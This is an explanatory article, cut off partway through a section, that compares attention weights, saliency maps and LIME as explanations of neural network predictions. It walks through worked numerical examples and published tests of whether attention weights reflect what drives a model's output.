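# Attention weights, saliency maps and LIME as explanations of neural network predictions

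## What the three tools try to explain

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into a prediction through a long chain of multiplications, additions and simple non-linear steps. The numbers it multiplies by, called weights, come from training on examples, and a network can have millions of them. People don't write these weights by hand, so they can't simply look up why the network labelled a film review "negative" or a photograph "soup bowl".

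Attention weights, saliency maps and LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) are three widely used methods of feature attribution. They give each part of an input, such as a word, pixel or image patch, a number for its importance to one prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines the task as taking a model and an input with d features and returning d numbers, one per feature. This is a narrow kind of explanation. The survey distinguishes it from interpretability, which belongs to models simple enough for a person to predict or audit from their structure, and from the broader family of explanations that includes rules, similar examples and statements of what would have changed the outcome.

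### How the networks process an input

A recurrent network processes a sequence one element at a time. In text, each word enters as a vector, a list of numbers. The network also keeps a second vector, the hidden state, which it updates at every word. The new hidden state hₜ depends on the current word xₜ and the previous hidden state hₜ₋₁. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes the basic update as joining these two vectors end to end and passing the result through one layer. Since hₜ₋₁ depends on hₜ₋₂, and so on back to the start, the hidden state at any position can carry information about every earlier word. For classification, according to *DeepSeer* (2023), which presents a debugging tool for recurrent networks, another small network usually converts the hidden state into one number per class, and the prediction is the class with the highest probability.

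In a toy version of this mixing, every vector is a single number and the hidden state follows the rule hₜ = 0.5 × hₜ₋₁ + xₜ, starting from zero. If "not" has the value −1 and "good" has the value 2, the hidden state is −1 after "not" and 0.5 × (−1) + 2 = 1.5 after "good". Without "not", it would be 2 at "good". Real networks use long vectors and non-linear updates, of which the long short-term memory (LSTM) is the best known. Bidirectional versions process the sentence from both ends, so the state at each position also depends on the words after it. An attention layer in such a network puts its weights on these hidden states, so a large weight at "good" applies to a state that also carries information from other words.

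Transformers, which use attention instead of recurrence, have since taken over most language work, but *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) still treats recurrent networks as a fundamental framework for understanding sequence models.

Convolutional networks, the classic design for images, work with filters. A filter is a small grid of weights that slides over the image and produces one number at each position. For example, if a row of four pixels has brightness 0, 0, 1, 1 and a filter subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour, the output is 0, 1, 0. The filter responds only at the edge between dark and light. Over a whole image, each filter's outputs form a grid called a feature map. Later layers apply their filters to the previous layer's feature maps and can respond to larger and more complicated patterns. At the end, fully connected layers, in which every output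 depends on every input, combine the maps into one score for each class.

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013), an early paper on saliency maps, used a network with five convolutional layers. The first had 64 filters and the others had 256 each. They were followed by fully connected layers that ended in 1,000 class scores. After training on 1.2 million photographs, the network ranked the correct class among its top five for about 82% of the validation images.

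A final step called the softmax turns scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. A class's probability can therefore change even when its own score doesn't. If two classes score 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 73%. If the second score drops to 0, the first class's probability rises to 88%. Simonyan and colleagues preferred class scores for this reason when they generated pictures of a class, and they also computed their saliency maps from class scores. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME, normally explains the probability. So a saliency map and a LIME explanation of the same prediction may explain slightly different quantities.

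### Gradients, and the weights a deep network lacks

A linear model's predictions can be explained directly from its weights. If a class score is S = 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5, increasing x₁ by 1 raises the score by 2, and increasing x₂ by 1 lowers it by 1. These rates of change make up the gradient, (2, −1), which equals the model's weights and is the same for every input.

Even in this case "importance" has two meanings. Simonyan and colleagues start from the size of the weight. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) point out in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that practitioners regularly inspect the weight multiplied by the feature's value. For the input (1, 3), x₁ has the larger weight, but the products are 2 and −3, so x₂ has the larger product in absolute value. The weight measures how sensitive the score is to a change in the feature, and the product measures how much the feature contributes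 to the current score. Both measures are valid, and some of the disagreement between attribution methods comes only from this difference in what they measure.

A deep network's class score is a highly non-linear function of the pixels, so no pixel has a fixed weight. The same bright pixel may raise the score for "dog" in one photograph and lower it in another, depending on what surrounds it. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* therefore approximates the score near a given image with a linear function, S(I) ≈ w·I + b, where w is the gradient at that image. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes w in a single backward pass. The gradient then serves as the pixel weights, but only for that image and small changes to it.

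Because gradients measure only the effect of small changes, they can miss an input that determines the output. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-input example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU, a common building block of deep networks, replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays at 1 for larger x. At x = 2, the output is due entirely to x, since it would be 0 if x were 0. But the gradient there is zero, because a slight change to x doesn't change the output. This is called saturation. *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (2020) notes that it also affects recurrent networks, which commonly use sigmoid and tanh functions. These functions flatten out, which drives the gradients to roughly zero.

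Giving x the credit meant comparing x = 2 with x = 0. Such a reference input is called a baseline and represents the absence of information. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that people also make this comparison when they assign blame, by implicitly imagining the cause away, and they suggest a black image as the baseline for object recognition. The choice of baseline can change how credit is divided, as Sarpong and Commey show with the model f = x₁ × x₂ at the input (1, 1). Against the baseline (0, 0), where changing either feature alone leaves the output at 0, two standard methods split the credit equally. Against (1, 0), only x₂ has changed, and a standard method gives it all the credit. This example supports the survey's conclusion that no feature attribution method is free of assumptions.

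### One prediction or a whole model

A local explanation concerns one prediction, while a global explanation concerns the model's behaviour in general. For a global explanation, Simonyan and colleagues generated an artificial image that gives a class, such as "goose", as high a score as possible while a penalty keeps the pixel values small. The image reflects what the network has learned about the class and is not tied to any photograph. Their saliency maps are local explanations, each computed for one photograph and one class.

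All three tools are local, meaning that they explain individual predictions, and a local explanation does not necessarily apply to the rest of the model. A spam filter might depend on the sender's address for most mail but on one odd word for a particular message. An explanation of that message would correctly point to the word, but it would not show how the filter classifies most mail. Ribeiro and colleagues make a similar distinction between trusting a prediction enough to act on it and trusting a model enough to deploy it. To help people decide whether to trust a model, they propose showing explanations of several representative predictions.

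This can work well for finding shortcuts, features that predict the label in the training data but not in the real world. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number correlated heavily with the class to be predicted. A model that used the ID would do well on validation data from the same source, so its accuracy would not reveal the problem. But the ID could appear near the top of the explanations for individual patients. If a few explanations show no shortcut, the model may still use one on other inputs.

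### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's "faithfulness", which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process, from its "plausibility", which is how convincing it is to people.

They illustrate the gap with an imaginary system that highlights words in a text. It highlights random content words when the model's output is correct and random punctuation marks when the output is wrong. Users find content words more convincing than commas, so they accept the correct outputs more often and the wrong ones less often, and their decisions improve. Yet the highlighting has no connection to how the model reached its outputs. The system would pass a test based on whether users thought the explanations made sense, or on whether users did better with them.

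That might be acceptable for some purposes, but not when a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the accompanying explanation shows how the model reached it. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that situation. They also argue that human judgement should play no part in evaluating faithfulness, because people who could tell a faithful explanation from an unfaithful one would already understand the model and not need the explanation.

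The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* shows how hard it is to judge an explanation by looking at it. A network correctly labelled a photograph of ramen as "soup bowl", with a probability of 50%. One saliency method highlighted ingredients such as the eggs and meat, and the area around the chopsticks. Another highlighted the egg and the upper part of the bowl. The network could have used either set of regions, and there is no known correct answer to check the maps against.

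Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly, for example by deleting the words that an explanation ranks highest and checking whether the prediction changes. Each test relies on its own assumptions. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because different tests may capture different aspects of it. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, since any explanation simpler than the model loses information. They ask for faithfulness to be judged by degree rather than as a yes or no, which seems the sensible standard for the three tools.

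### What each tool needs and returns

| Tool | What it needs | What it returns | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | A model with an attention layer, and access to that layer | A non-negative weight for each position in the sequence, summing to one | Almost nothing extra, since the model computes the weights while making the prediction |
| Saliency map | Access to the model's gradients | A map of importance over the pixels, for one class | One backward pass for the basic version |
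| LIME | Only the ability to submit inputs and see outputs | Signed weights on a limited number of words or superpixels (connected patches of similar pixels) | Often thousands of runs of the model |

Attention weights are part of the model, whereas saliency maps and LIME are post-hoc methods applied to a trained model. Jacovi and Goldberg warn against inferring from this that attention is the most faithful of the three, because the claim that a method is "inherently interpretable" needs the same testing as any other.

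The outputs also differ in whether they can show evidence against a prediction. Attention weights cannot, because they are never negative, and the basic saliency map discards the sign of the gradient. LIME's weights can be positive or negative. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts flu, and LIME assigns positive weights to "sneeze" and "headache" and a negative weight to "no fatigue". LIME gets these weights by making many altered copies of the input, recording the model's output for each, and fitting a simple surrogate model to the results.

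Running the model on all those copies takes time. In 2016, a LIME explanation with 5,000 samples took under three seconds on a laptop when the model was a random forest, a collection of decision trees. For Inception, Google's image network, each explanation took around ten minutes. Hardware is much faster now, but LIME still needs many runs of the model, while a basic saliency map needs one forward and one backward pass.

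Writers usually pair attention with recurrent networks and saliency maps with convolutional ones, but this is only a custom, since gradients exist for any differentiable model. *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (2015) applied them to three recurrent networks and the sentence "I hate the movie". All three gave "hate" high saliency, and the bidirectional LSTM gave the other words almost none. *Notes on Deep Learning for NLP* (2018) also uses saliency maps on text, showing them over the words of film reviews for a convolutional network.

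Attention spread in the opposite direction, from text to images. *Attention, Please! A Survey of Neural Attention Models in Deep Learning* (Correia and Colombini, 2021) traces its rise in deep learning to recurrent translation models of 2014, after which researchers added it to convolutional networks and other computer vision systems. Early translation models had to compress a whole sentence into one vector of fixed length, and their quality fell quickly as sentences grew longer. Attention let the network draw on a separate vector for each position in the sentence. Its inventors built it to improve translations of long sentences, and researchers later came to treat its weights as explanations.

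## How attention weights are computed in a recurrent network and read as an explanation

Some early translation networks had two recurrent parts. An encoder compressed each sentence into a single vector, and a decoder turned that vector into a translation one word at a time. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that using a single vector limited these networks' performance. One of their English test sentences, about a doctor's right to admit patients, ended with "based on his status as a health care worker at a hospital". A single-vector network translated the first part correctly but ended with the French for "based on his state of health".

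Bahdanau and colleagues' network keeps the encoder's hidden state at every position. Before producing each French word, it scores every English position by comparing the hidden state there with the decoder's latest state. A softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and the decoder receives the weighted average of the hidden states. Translating 20 words into 20 words requires 400 weights, and Bahdanau and colleagues thought this amount of computation acceptable for sentences of 15 to 40 words.

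The change raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale up to 100, from 17.8 to 26.8 on 3,003 test sentences when both networks had trained on sentences of up to 50 words. An attention network trained only on sentences of up to 30 words scored 21.5, still higher than the single-vector network trained on the longer sentences. The better attention network's translation quality didn't fall even on sentences of 50 words or more.

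Bahdanau and colleagues also drew the weights as a grid, with the English words along one side, the French words along the other and brighter cells for larger weights. Most bright cells lay on the diagonal, since the two languages share much of their word order. The bright cells for "European Economic Area" ran in the opposite direction, because French puts the noun first ("zone économique européenne"). When the network produced the "l'" of "l'homme", it gave weight to both "the" and "man", which makes sense because the form of the French article depends on the word after it.

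Bahdanau and colleagues printed four grids of attention weights, three of them for randomly selected sentences. They concluded that the alignments agreed well with their intuition and that the grids showed which source positions mattered more for each French word. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, this is evidence of plausibility, because the weights look right to someone who knows both languages. It doesn't show how much each translated word depended on the source positions with high weights.

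### From hidden states to a prediction

Attention soon spread from translation to classification, where people made more of it as an explanation. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, remark that translation researchers don't usually emphasise interpretability, although attention is perhaps most common there. A classifier has one output per text, so it needs only one set of weights. The standard design, which Jain and Wallace use for their experiments, has five steps:

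1. The recurrent network turns the T words of the text into T hidden states, h₁ to h_T.
2. A scoring function gives each hidden state a number, eₜ.
3. A softmax turns the scores into attention weights: αₜ = exp(eₜ) / (exp(e₁) + … + exp(e_T)).
4. The network averages the hidden states under these weights: h̄ = α₁h₁ + … + α_T h_T.
5. An output layer multiplies the average by a vector θ to give the class score, S = θ·h̄. With two classes, the sigmoid function 1 / (1 + exp(−S)) turns the score into a probability.

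The scoring function compares each hidden state with another vector, the query q. In translation the query is the decoder's state, and in question answering it can be the hidden state for the question. A text classifier has no natural query, so the network often learns one in training and uses it for every text.

There are two usual scoring formulas. Additive scoring comes from Bahdanau and colleagues:

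eₜ = v · tanh(W₁hₜ + W₂q)

Here W₁ and W₂ are matrices and v is a vector, all learned in training. The tanh function squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1, and v then combines the results into a single score. Scaled dot-product scoring, which Jain and Wallace credit to a 2017 paper by Vaswani and colleagues, is simpler:

eₜ = (hₜ · q) / √m

The dot product multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the results, and m is the length of the vectors. If hₜ = (1, 2, 0, 1) and q = (2, 1, 3, 0), the dot product is 4, and dividing by √4 gives a score of 2. Without the division, longer vectors would tend to produce larger scores, and the softmax would put nearly all the weight on one position. Transformers commonly use the dot-product form. Jain and Wallace tried both forms with recurrent networks and got comparable results.

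Training adjusts the scoring function together with the rest of the network, without labels for which words should receive weight. In the standard design, the only training objective is to make the predictions more accurate.

### Three words, worked through

Suppose a classifier estimates the probability that the film review "waste of time" is positive. The attention scores of the three words are 2, 0 and 1. Their exponentials are 7.39, 1 and 2.72, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives the attention weights.

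Since the output layer is linear, the class score splits exactly into one term per position: S = α₁(θ·h₁) + α₂(θ·h₂) + α₃(θ·h₃). Each θ·hₜ is what the hidden state hₜ would contribute if it had all the weight. Suppose these values are −3, 0.5 and −1.

| Word | Score | Attention weight | Contribution of the hidden state | Weight × contribution | Heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| waste | 2 | 0.665 | −3 | −2.00 | █████████████ |
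| of | 0 | 0.090 | 0.5 | 0.05 | ██ |
| time | 1 | 0.245 | −1 | −0.24 | █████ |

The total is about −2.2, and the sigmoid gives a probability of about 0.10, so the classifier labels the review negative. Papers usually show the weights as a heatmap, in which a darker background marks a larger weight. Here "waste" would be dark, "time" pale and "of" almost white. A reader would naturally conclude that the classifier called the review negative mainly because of "waste", which is a fair description of the sum for these numbers.

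But the heatmap shows only the weights, and the same weights can produce very different sums. If the contributions were 3, −0.5 and 1, the weighted sum would be about +2.2 and the probability about 0.90. The review would now be classified as positive, but the heatmap would look the same. An attention weight has no sign, so a dark word may have pushed the score up or down.

A weight also doesn't reflect the content of the hidden state it multiplies. Suppose the contributions are instead −0.5, 0.5 and −7.8. The total is again about −2.2, but "waste" now supplies only −0.33 of it and "time" −1.91. "Waste" is still the darkest word in the heatmap. A reader needs the contributions as well as the weights to tell these cases apart, and the heatmap shows only the weights.

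The softmax also makes each weight relative to the others in the same text. Adding 10 to every score changes none of the weights, because only the differences between scores matter, and the weights must sum to one even if no word is informative. The average film review in the collection Jain and Wallace used has 179 words, so equal weights would be about 0.006 each. A weight of 0.09 would be high there, but it is the smallest in the three-word review. Comparing raw weights between texts of different lengths is therefore misleading.

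### Words and sentences in reviews

In *Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2016) applied attention to words and then to sentences. A recurrent network processes each sentence, and an attention layer averages its hidden states into a sentence vector. A second recurrent network and attention layer combine the sentence vectors into a document vector in the same way. Both attention layers use additive scoring with a learned query, which the paper compares to the fixed question "what is the informative word". Yang and colleagues wanted attention to improve accuracy and give some insight into which words and sentences led to a classification.

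They tested the design on six sets of reviews and questions. Attention was more accurate than plain averaging, which gives every word and sentence the same weight, on all six, but only by 0.6 to 1.6 percentage points. On Yelp restaurant reviews from 2013, accuracy was 68.2% with attention, 67.0% with plain averaging and 65.1% with the best earlier system, so most of the improvement over that system came from the two-level structure.

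Yang and colleagues displayed the weights by colouring sentences red and words blue. The depth of blue was the word's weight multiplied by the square root of its sentence's weight. A word with weight 0.5 in a sentence with weight 0.04 gets 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, whereas plain multiplication would give 0.02. They chose the square root so that important words in unimportant sentences would stay visible. This is reasonable for a picture, but it means the shades aren't the weights the network used.

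In the examples, the network gave high weights to words such as "delicious", "amazing" and "terrible". In a question about why zebras have stripes, which it correctly classified as science and mathematics, it gave high weights to "camouflage" and "predator". Yang and colleagues inferred that the network selects informative words and can also use context across sentences. They illustrate the use of context with a glowing review in which the customer says they don't even like scallops. This remark sounds negative alone, but the network gave it little weight. Yang and colleagues took this to mean that the network had recognised the review as positive and so ignored the remark. However, the low weights could simply reflect how the text was split. In the review as displayed, full stops break the remark into fragments such as "even" and "like", which carry little sentiment by themselves.

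Their better evidence is a set of plots, one for each star rating, showing the weights of the word "good" across all the Yelp 2013 test reviews. The weights clustered near zero in one-star reviews and rose with the rating. The weights of "bad" fell as the rating rose. So the weight of a word depends on its context, as a useful measure of importance should. But the plots don't measure how much the output would change if the word were missing.

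### Visits in a patient's record

*RETAIN* (Choi, Bahadori and colleagues, 2016) addresses the problem that a recurrent hidden state mixes together everything before it. The network predicts heart failure from patient records, in which each visit is a set of codes for diagnoses, drugs and procedures. It represents each visit as the sum of the vectors for its codes, without mixing in other visits, and uses recurrence only to compute the attention weights. The recurrent parts run backwards from the latest visit, which Choi and colleagues compare to a doctor working from the present to the past.

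Each visit j gets an ordinary attention weight αⱼ, and these weights sum to one over the visits. It also gets a vector βⱼ, with entries between −1 and 1, that turns each entry of the visit vector up, down or negative. Choi and colleagues added this vector because αⱼ alone shows which visit is influential "but not why". Since the output is linear in the codes once the weights are fixed, the contribution of one recorded code to the score has an exact formula:

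contribution = αⱼ × w · (βⱼ ⊙ u)

Here u is the code's vector, w is the output layer's weight vector, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. If u = (1, 2), w = (2, 1), αⱼ = 0.5 and βⱼ = (0.8, −0.2), then βⱼ ⊙ u is (0.8, −0.4), its dot product with w is 1.2, and the contribution is 0.6. If the first entry of βⱼ were −0.8, the contribution would be −1, even with the same attention weight for the visit. RETAIN therefore provides the sign and content that an ordinary attention heatmap lacks.

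RETAIN's design did not visibly reduce accuracy. Choi and colleagues used data from 3,884 patients with heart failure and 28,903 without. RETAIN ranked a random patient with heart failure above a random patient without it about 87% of the time, the same as an ordinary recurrent network. The figure for logistic regression, a simple linear model, was 79%. A version of RETAIN with only the visit weights also reached 87%, so the benefit of the extra vector was in the explanation.

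Choi and colleagues displayed the contributions for one patient as a timeline. The patient had visited for skin problems before developing an irregular heartbeat, heart valve disease and narrowed arteries. The skin codes contributed little and the recent heart codes a lot, and RETAIN predicted a 24.7% risk of heart failure. When Choi and colleagues reversed the order of the visits, so that the heart problems came first, the predicted risk fell to 9.0%. They inferred that the model uses the order of events, which a model based on total counts of codes cannot do. This test is stronger evidence than a heatmap because they changed the input and measured the effect on the output.

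Choi and colleagues also added two heart drugs to the record. The drugs made negative contributions, and the predicted risk fell to 21.7%. The researchers said this suggests that proper medication can reduce a patient's risk. That claim is too strong, because the result only shows how the model's output changed for one edited record and can't establish whether the drugs help real patients.

In the same test, adding the drugs also reduced the contributions of heart valve disease and irregular heartbeat at the last visit, although those codes hadn't changed. The formula holds the weights fixed, but the weights come from recurrent networks that process all the visits, so a new code can alter the contributions of the others. The contributions correctly divide up the score for the existing record, but they can't be used to predict what the score would be if a code were removed.

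### Regions of a photograph

Attention layers can also average over places in an image. *Show, Attend and Tell* (Xu, Ba and colleagues, 2015) describes a network that generates captions for photographs. A convolutional network turns the photograph into a 14 × 14 grid of vectors, each with 512 numbers taken from the feature maps at that position. An LSTM then produces the caption one word at a time, and for each word an attention layer computes 196 new weights, one for each grid position. In the "soft" version, the LSTM receives the weighted average of the vectors. In the "hard" version, it receives the vector from a single position, drawn at random with the weights as probabilities.

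To display the soft weights for a word, Xu and colleagues enlarged the grid by a factor of 16, to the input's 224 × 224 pixels, blurred it and laid it over the photograph as white patches. The maps often highlighted the object that the word named, such as a teddy bear. They said that the alignments correspond "very strongly with human intuition". They also used the maps to see why captions went wrong, which is a good use because a map can suggest a cause that someone can then check. For the incorrect caption "A woman holding a clock in her hand", the map for "clock" shows where in the photograph to look for something that might resemble a clock.

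The maps are less exact than they look. Each grid position covers 16 × 16 pixels in the display, but Xu and colleagues note that its vector depends on a much larger area, which overlaps heavily with its neighbours' areas. They also trained the network with a penalty that pushed it to spread its weight evenly over the image in the course of a caption. They found that this improved the captions, but it also means that the maps partly reflect a rule they imposed.

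The soft version also multiplies the average by a factor between 0 and 1, which it computes anew for each word, before passing it to the LSTM. The maps don't show this factor. If it is 0.05, the image has almost no influence through the attention layer at that step, but the weights still sum to one and the map still shows bright patches. The LSTM's state and the previous word also affect the choice of each word, so after "holding a clock in her", a network trained on many captions may produce "hand" whatever the map highlights.

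### The assumption behind the heatmaps

These readings all assume, as Jain and Wallace put it, that inputs with high attention weights are responsible for the model's output. They cite the papers on RETAIN and image captioning among many that claim attention makes models interpretable, and they admit that one of the two had himself presented attention this way. As far as they knew, nobody had formally tested the assumption. Their opening example is a real film review containing the phrase "what a waste of time". The classifier scored it 0.01, clearly negative, and the heatmap highlighted "waste". They call it "tempting" to conclude that this word was largely responsible for the score.

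Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, examine the assumption that attention weights rank items by how much they mattered to the output. They apply it to the hidden states that enter the attention layer, whereas Jain and Wallace apply it to the words themselves. The claim about words is stronger because it also requires each hidden state to represent the word at its position. Serrano and Smith deliberately chose the weaker claim and still found the weights to be only a noisy guide to importance.

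The assumption is plausible for two reasons. Kitada (2023), in *Improving Prediction Performance and Model Interpretability through Attention Mechanisms*, points out that recurrent networks usually have their attention layer just before the final layer, so training should give more weight to whatever contributes to the prediction. In the standard classifier, the output layer also receives only the weighted average, and a hidden state with a weight of zero adds nothing to that average.

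The word at that position still affects the average, however, through the hidden states of its neighbours. In the toy network from the previous section, the hidden state at "good" was 2 without "not" and 1.5 after it. If an attention layer puts all its weight on "good", a heatmap would leave "not" blank, even though "not" has lowered the average from 2 to 1.5.

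## Tests of whether attention weights show what drives a prediction

If words with high attention weights are responsible for a prediction, the weights should agree at least roughly with other measures of importance, and moving the weights to different words should change the prediction. Jain and Wallace tested both expectations in 2019 and found that recurrent networks did not consistently meet either one.

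They used the standard classifier with a bidirectional LSTM. Seven of their datasets have two classes, such as positive or negative film reviews, newsgroup posts about hockey or baseball, and hospital discharge summaries with or without a diabetes diagnosis. The others involve answering questions about a text or deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For comparison, they trained networks with no recurrent part, in which each "hidden state" comes from a single word and the network averages the words' vectors, weighted by attention.

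### Agreement with gradients and deletion

Jain and Wallace compared attention with two other measures. The first was the size of the gradient for each word, calculated with the attention weights kept fixed. The second was how much the output changed when they removed one word and ran the network again.

They compared the resulting rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are the same, −1 when they are opposite and around 0 when they are unrelated. Tau is the number of word pairs that the two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. In the review "waste of time", attention ranked the words "waste", "time", "of". If deletion ranked them "time", "waste", "of", the two rankings would agree on two pairs and disagree on one, so tau would be (2 − 1) / 3 = 0.33.

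The table gives average correlations with the attention weights. Where there are two numbers, they belong to the two classes.

| Task | Recurrent network, gradients | Recurrent network, deletion | Averaged words, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb film reviews | 0.44, 0.43 | 0.34, 0.34 | 0.67, 0.68 |
| 20 Newsgroups (baseball, hockey) | 0.07, 0.21 | 0.06, 0.20 | 0.79, 0.75 |
| Diabetes (absent, present) | 0.42, 0.40 | 0.41, 0.45 | 0.75, 0.75 |
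| Questions about CNN articles | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

Jain and Wallace report somewhat different values in a revised version of the paper, such as 0.37 and about 0.65 for IMDb, but the pattern is the same. The correlations are much higher in the last column than in the first. Both columns use the same texts and type of attention, and the main difference is that each attention weight in the last column applies to one word instead of a mixture of words. This suggests that the mixing in the recurrent part causes much of the disagreement.

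Irrelevant words can also lower the correlation. A long review contains many of them, and their order in any ranking is close to arbitrary. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this but point out that the same noise should also reduce the agreement between gradients and deletion. Those two measures agreed with each other better than either agreed with attention, by about 0.2 to 0.25 on average. The one exception was the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

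They also don't claim that gradients or deletion give the true importance of a word. Later work supports this caution. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the debate, describes a comparison by Neely and colleagues in which attention, LIME and several other established methods agreed only slightly with each other. Neely and colleagues concluded that agreement between methods shouldn't be a criterion for judging them. The correlation test therefore shows that attention measures something different from gradients and deletion in recurrent networks, but it can't show by itself which of them is wrong.

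### Moving the weights to other words

In the second test, Jain and Wallace kept a text's hidden states fixed, shuffled the attention weights among them 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. This test doesn't need another measure of importance. For the film review containing "what a waste of time", the median change was 0.006. Every dataset had texts in which one word had a large share of the attention weight but shuffling changed the output little.

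They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones but left the output almost unchanged. For the two-class tasks, they allowed the probability to change by at most 0.01. They measured the difference between the sets of weights with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets and about 0.69, its maximum, for sets that put weight on entirely different words. For many texts, the search found weights with a divergence close to this maximum. In the film review, it moved the emphasis from "waste" to "was", and the output stayed at 0.01. Such alternatives were only slightly harder to find when one word had a dominant weight.

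The diabetes task was a partial exception, because moving the weights did change the network's output when it predicted diabetes. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words in those summaries are very reliable signs of the disease, so the prediction drops when the network gives them too little weight.

The review "waste of time" can show why the weights often matter so little. In the original example, contributions of −3, 0.5 and −1 under weights of 0.665, 0.090 and 0.245 gave a class score of about −2.2 and a probability of 0.10. Swapping the weights of "waste" and "of" would change the score to −0.18 and the probability to 0.45. Now suppose the recurrent network has spread the negative evidence evenly, so that each hidden state contributes −2.2:

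S = α₁(−2.2) + α₂(−2.2) + α₃(−2.2) = −2.2 × (α₁ + α₂ + α₃) = −2.2

The weights sum to one, so they drop out of the result. The probability would be 0.10 whichever word the heatmap highlighted, even if all the weight were on "of".

Real hidden states don't need to be this uniform for the effect to appear. A weighted average lies between its smallest and largest terms, so if the contributions range from −2.4 to −2.0, no choice of weights can move the probability outside the range 0.08 to 0.12. Mohankumar and colleagues found that the hidden states of an LSTM are often very similar to each other, which is direct evidence for this explanation (cited in Bastings and Filippova, 2020, *The elephant in the interpretability room*). This finding has led researchers to try training networks with more varied hidden states.

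The highlighted word, "waste", can still matter a great deal to the output, because deleting it would also change the hidden states at "of" and "time". The test shows only that the output doesn't depend much on how the attention layer distributes its weight.

The sigmoid function may also hide some of the effect of changing the attention weights. Raising a class score from −6 to −4.6 raises the probability only from 0.002 to 0.01. For very confident predictions, new weights can therefore change the score noticeably but barely change the probability.

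### Erasing the weights

Serrano and Smith removed weights instead of rearranging them. They set a weight to zero, scaled up the others so that they summed to one again, and recomputed the output from the same hidden states. In "waste of time", with the original contributions, removing the weight on "waste" leaves "of" with a weight of 0.269 and "time" with 0.731. The score becomes −0.60, and the probability of a positive review rises from 0.10 to 0.36. The hidden state at "waste" mattered, but the classifier would still call the review negative.

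In "Is Attention Interpretable?", Serrano and Smith used datasets with five or ten classes. The models predicted the topics of Yahoo Answers questions and the ratings of IMDb, Amazon and Yelp reviews. In hierarchical networks like that of Yang and colleagues, they erased the attention weights of individual sentences. Erasing the highest weight nearly always changed the output more than erasing the weight of a random sentence. In the few cases where it didn't, the two weights were usually similar. This is evidence that attention weights carry some information about how important a sentence is to the prediction.

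However, erasing the top sentence left the predicted class unchanged for 86% to 91% of the texts, depending on the dataset. Serrano and Smith found this surprising because the texts typically had ten sentences or fewer. One likely reason is repetition within a text. A question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any of which is enough to classify it. In that case the top sentence is a real reason for the prediction, even though erasing it doesn't change the predicted class. The rarity of decision flips is therefore only weak evidence against attention as an explanation.

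In their better test, Serrano and Smith erased several attention weights, working down a ranking until the predicted class changed. A ranking that reflects importance should need few erasures. They compared ranking by attention weight with other rankings, including one by the gradient of the predicted class's probability with respect to each attention weight. The attention and gradient rankings were compared in 16 models with an encoder, a recurrent or convolutional part that mixes each word with its context before the attention layer. In 10 of the models, the gradient ranking needed fewer erasures than the attention ranking for more than half of the test texts. In all 16, the gradient ranking needed fewer on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking did.

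The formula for the class score S explains this result better than repetition in the texts does, since the same repetition affects both rankings. The gradient of S with respect to αₜ is θ·hₜ, a contribution that an attention heatmap leaves out.

In an earlier variation of the example, "waste", "of" and "time" had contributions of −0.5, 0.5 and −7.8. Attention still ranks "waste" first, but erasing it lowers the probability from 0.10 to 0.004, which strengthens the negative prediction. The gradient ranking starts with "time", and erasing that raises the probability to 0.41. If a quick alternative like this often finds a smaller set, the attention ranking hasn't found the smallest set that the decision depends on. This holds even though the gradient ranking may not be the best possible one, and Serrano and Smith don't treat it as the truth.

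How much the encoder mixed words together again made a large difference. In recurrent networks with a single attention layer over hundreds of words, Serrano and Smith often had to erase a large share of the words before the decision changed. With convolutional encoders, which combine a word with only a few neighbours, they had to erase a much smaller share. Without any encoder the share was smaller still, and attention ranked the words about as well as the gradients did, or better. This matches the high correlations that Jain and Wallace found for averaged words. Both results suggest that attention weights are a better guide to importance when each weight applies to something close to a single word.

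Serrano and Smith admit that the erasure test defines importance narrowly. It counts only changes in the predicted class. A heavily weighted sentence might mainly affect the probabilities of other classes, and the test would not count that sentence as important.

### Objections to the alternative weights

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but rejected the conclusions that Jain and Wallace drew from shuffled and alternative weights. Their first objection was that Jain and Wallace overwrote the attention weights separately for each text, even though the attention layer trains together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace didn't show that any single trained network would produce those weights, so an alternative heatmap might not correspond to any possible model.

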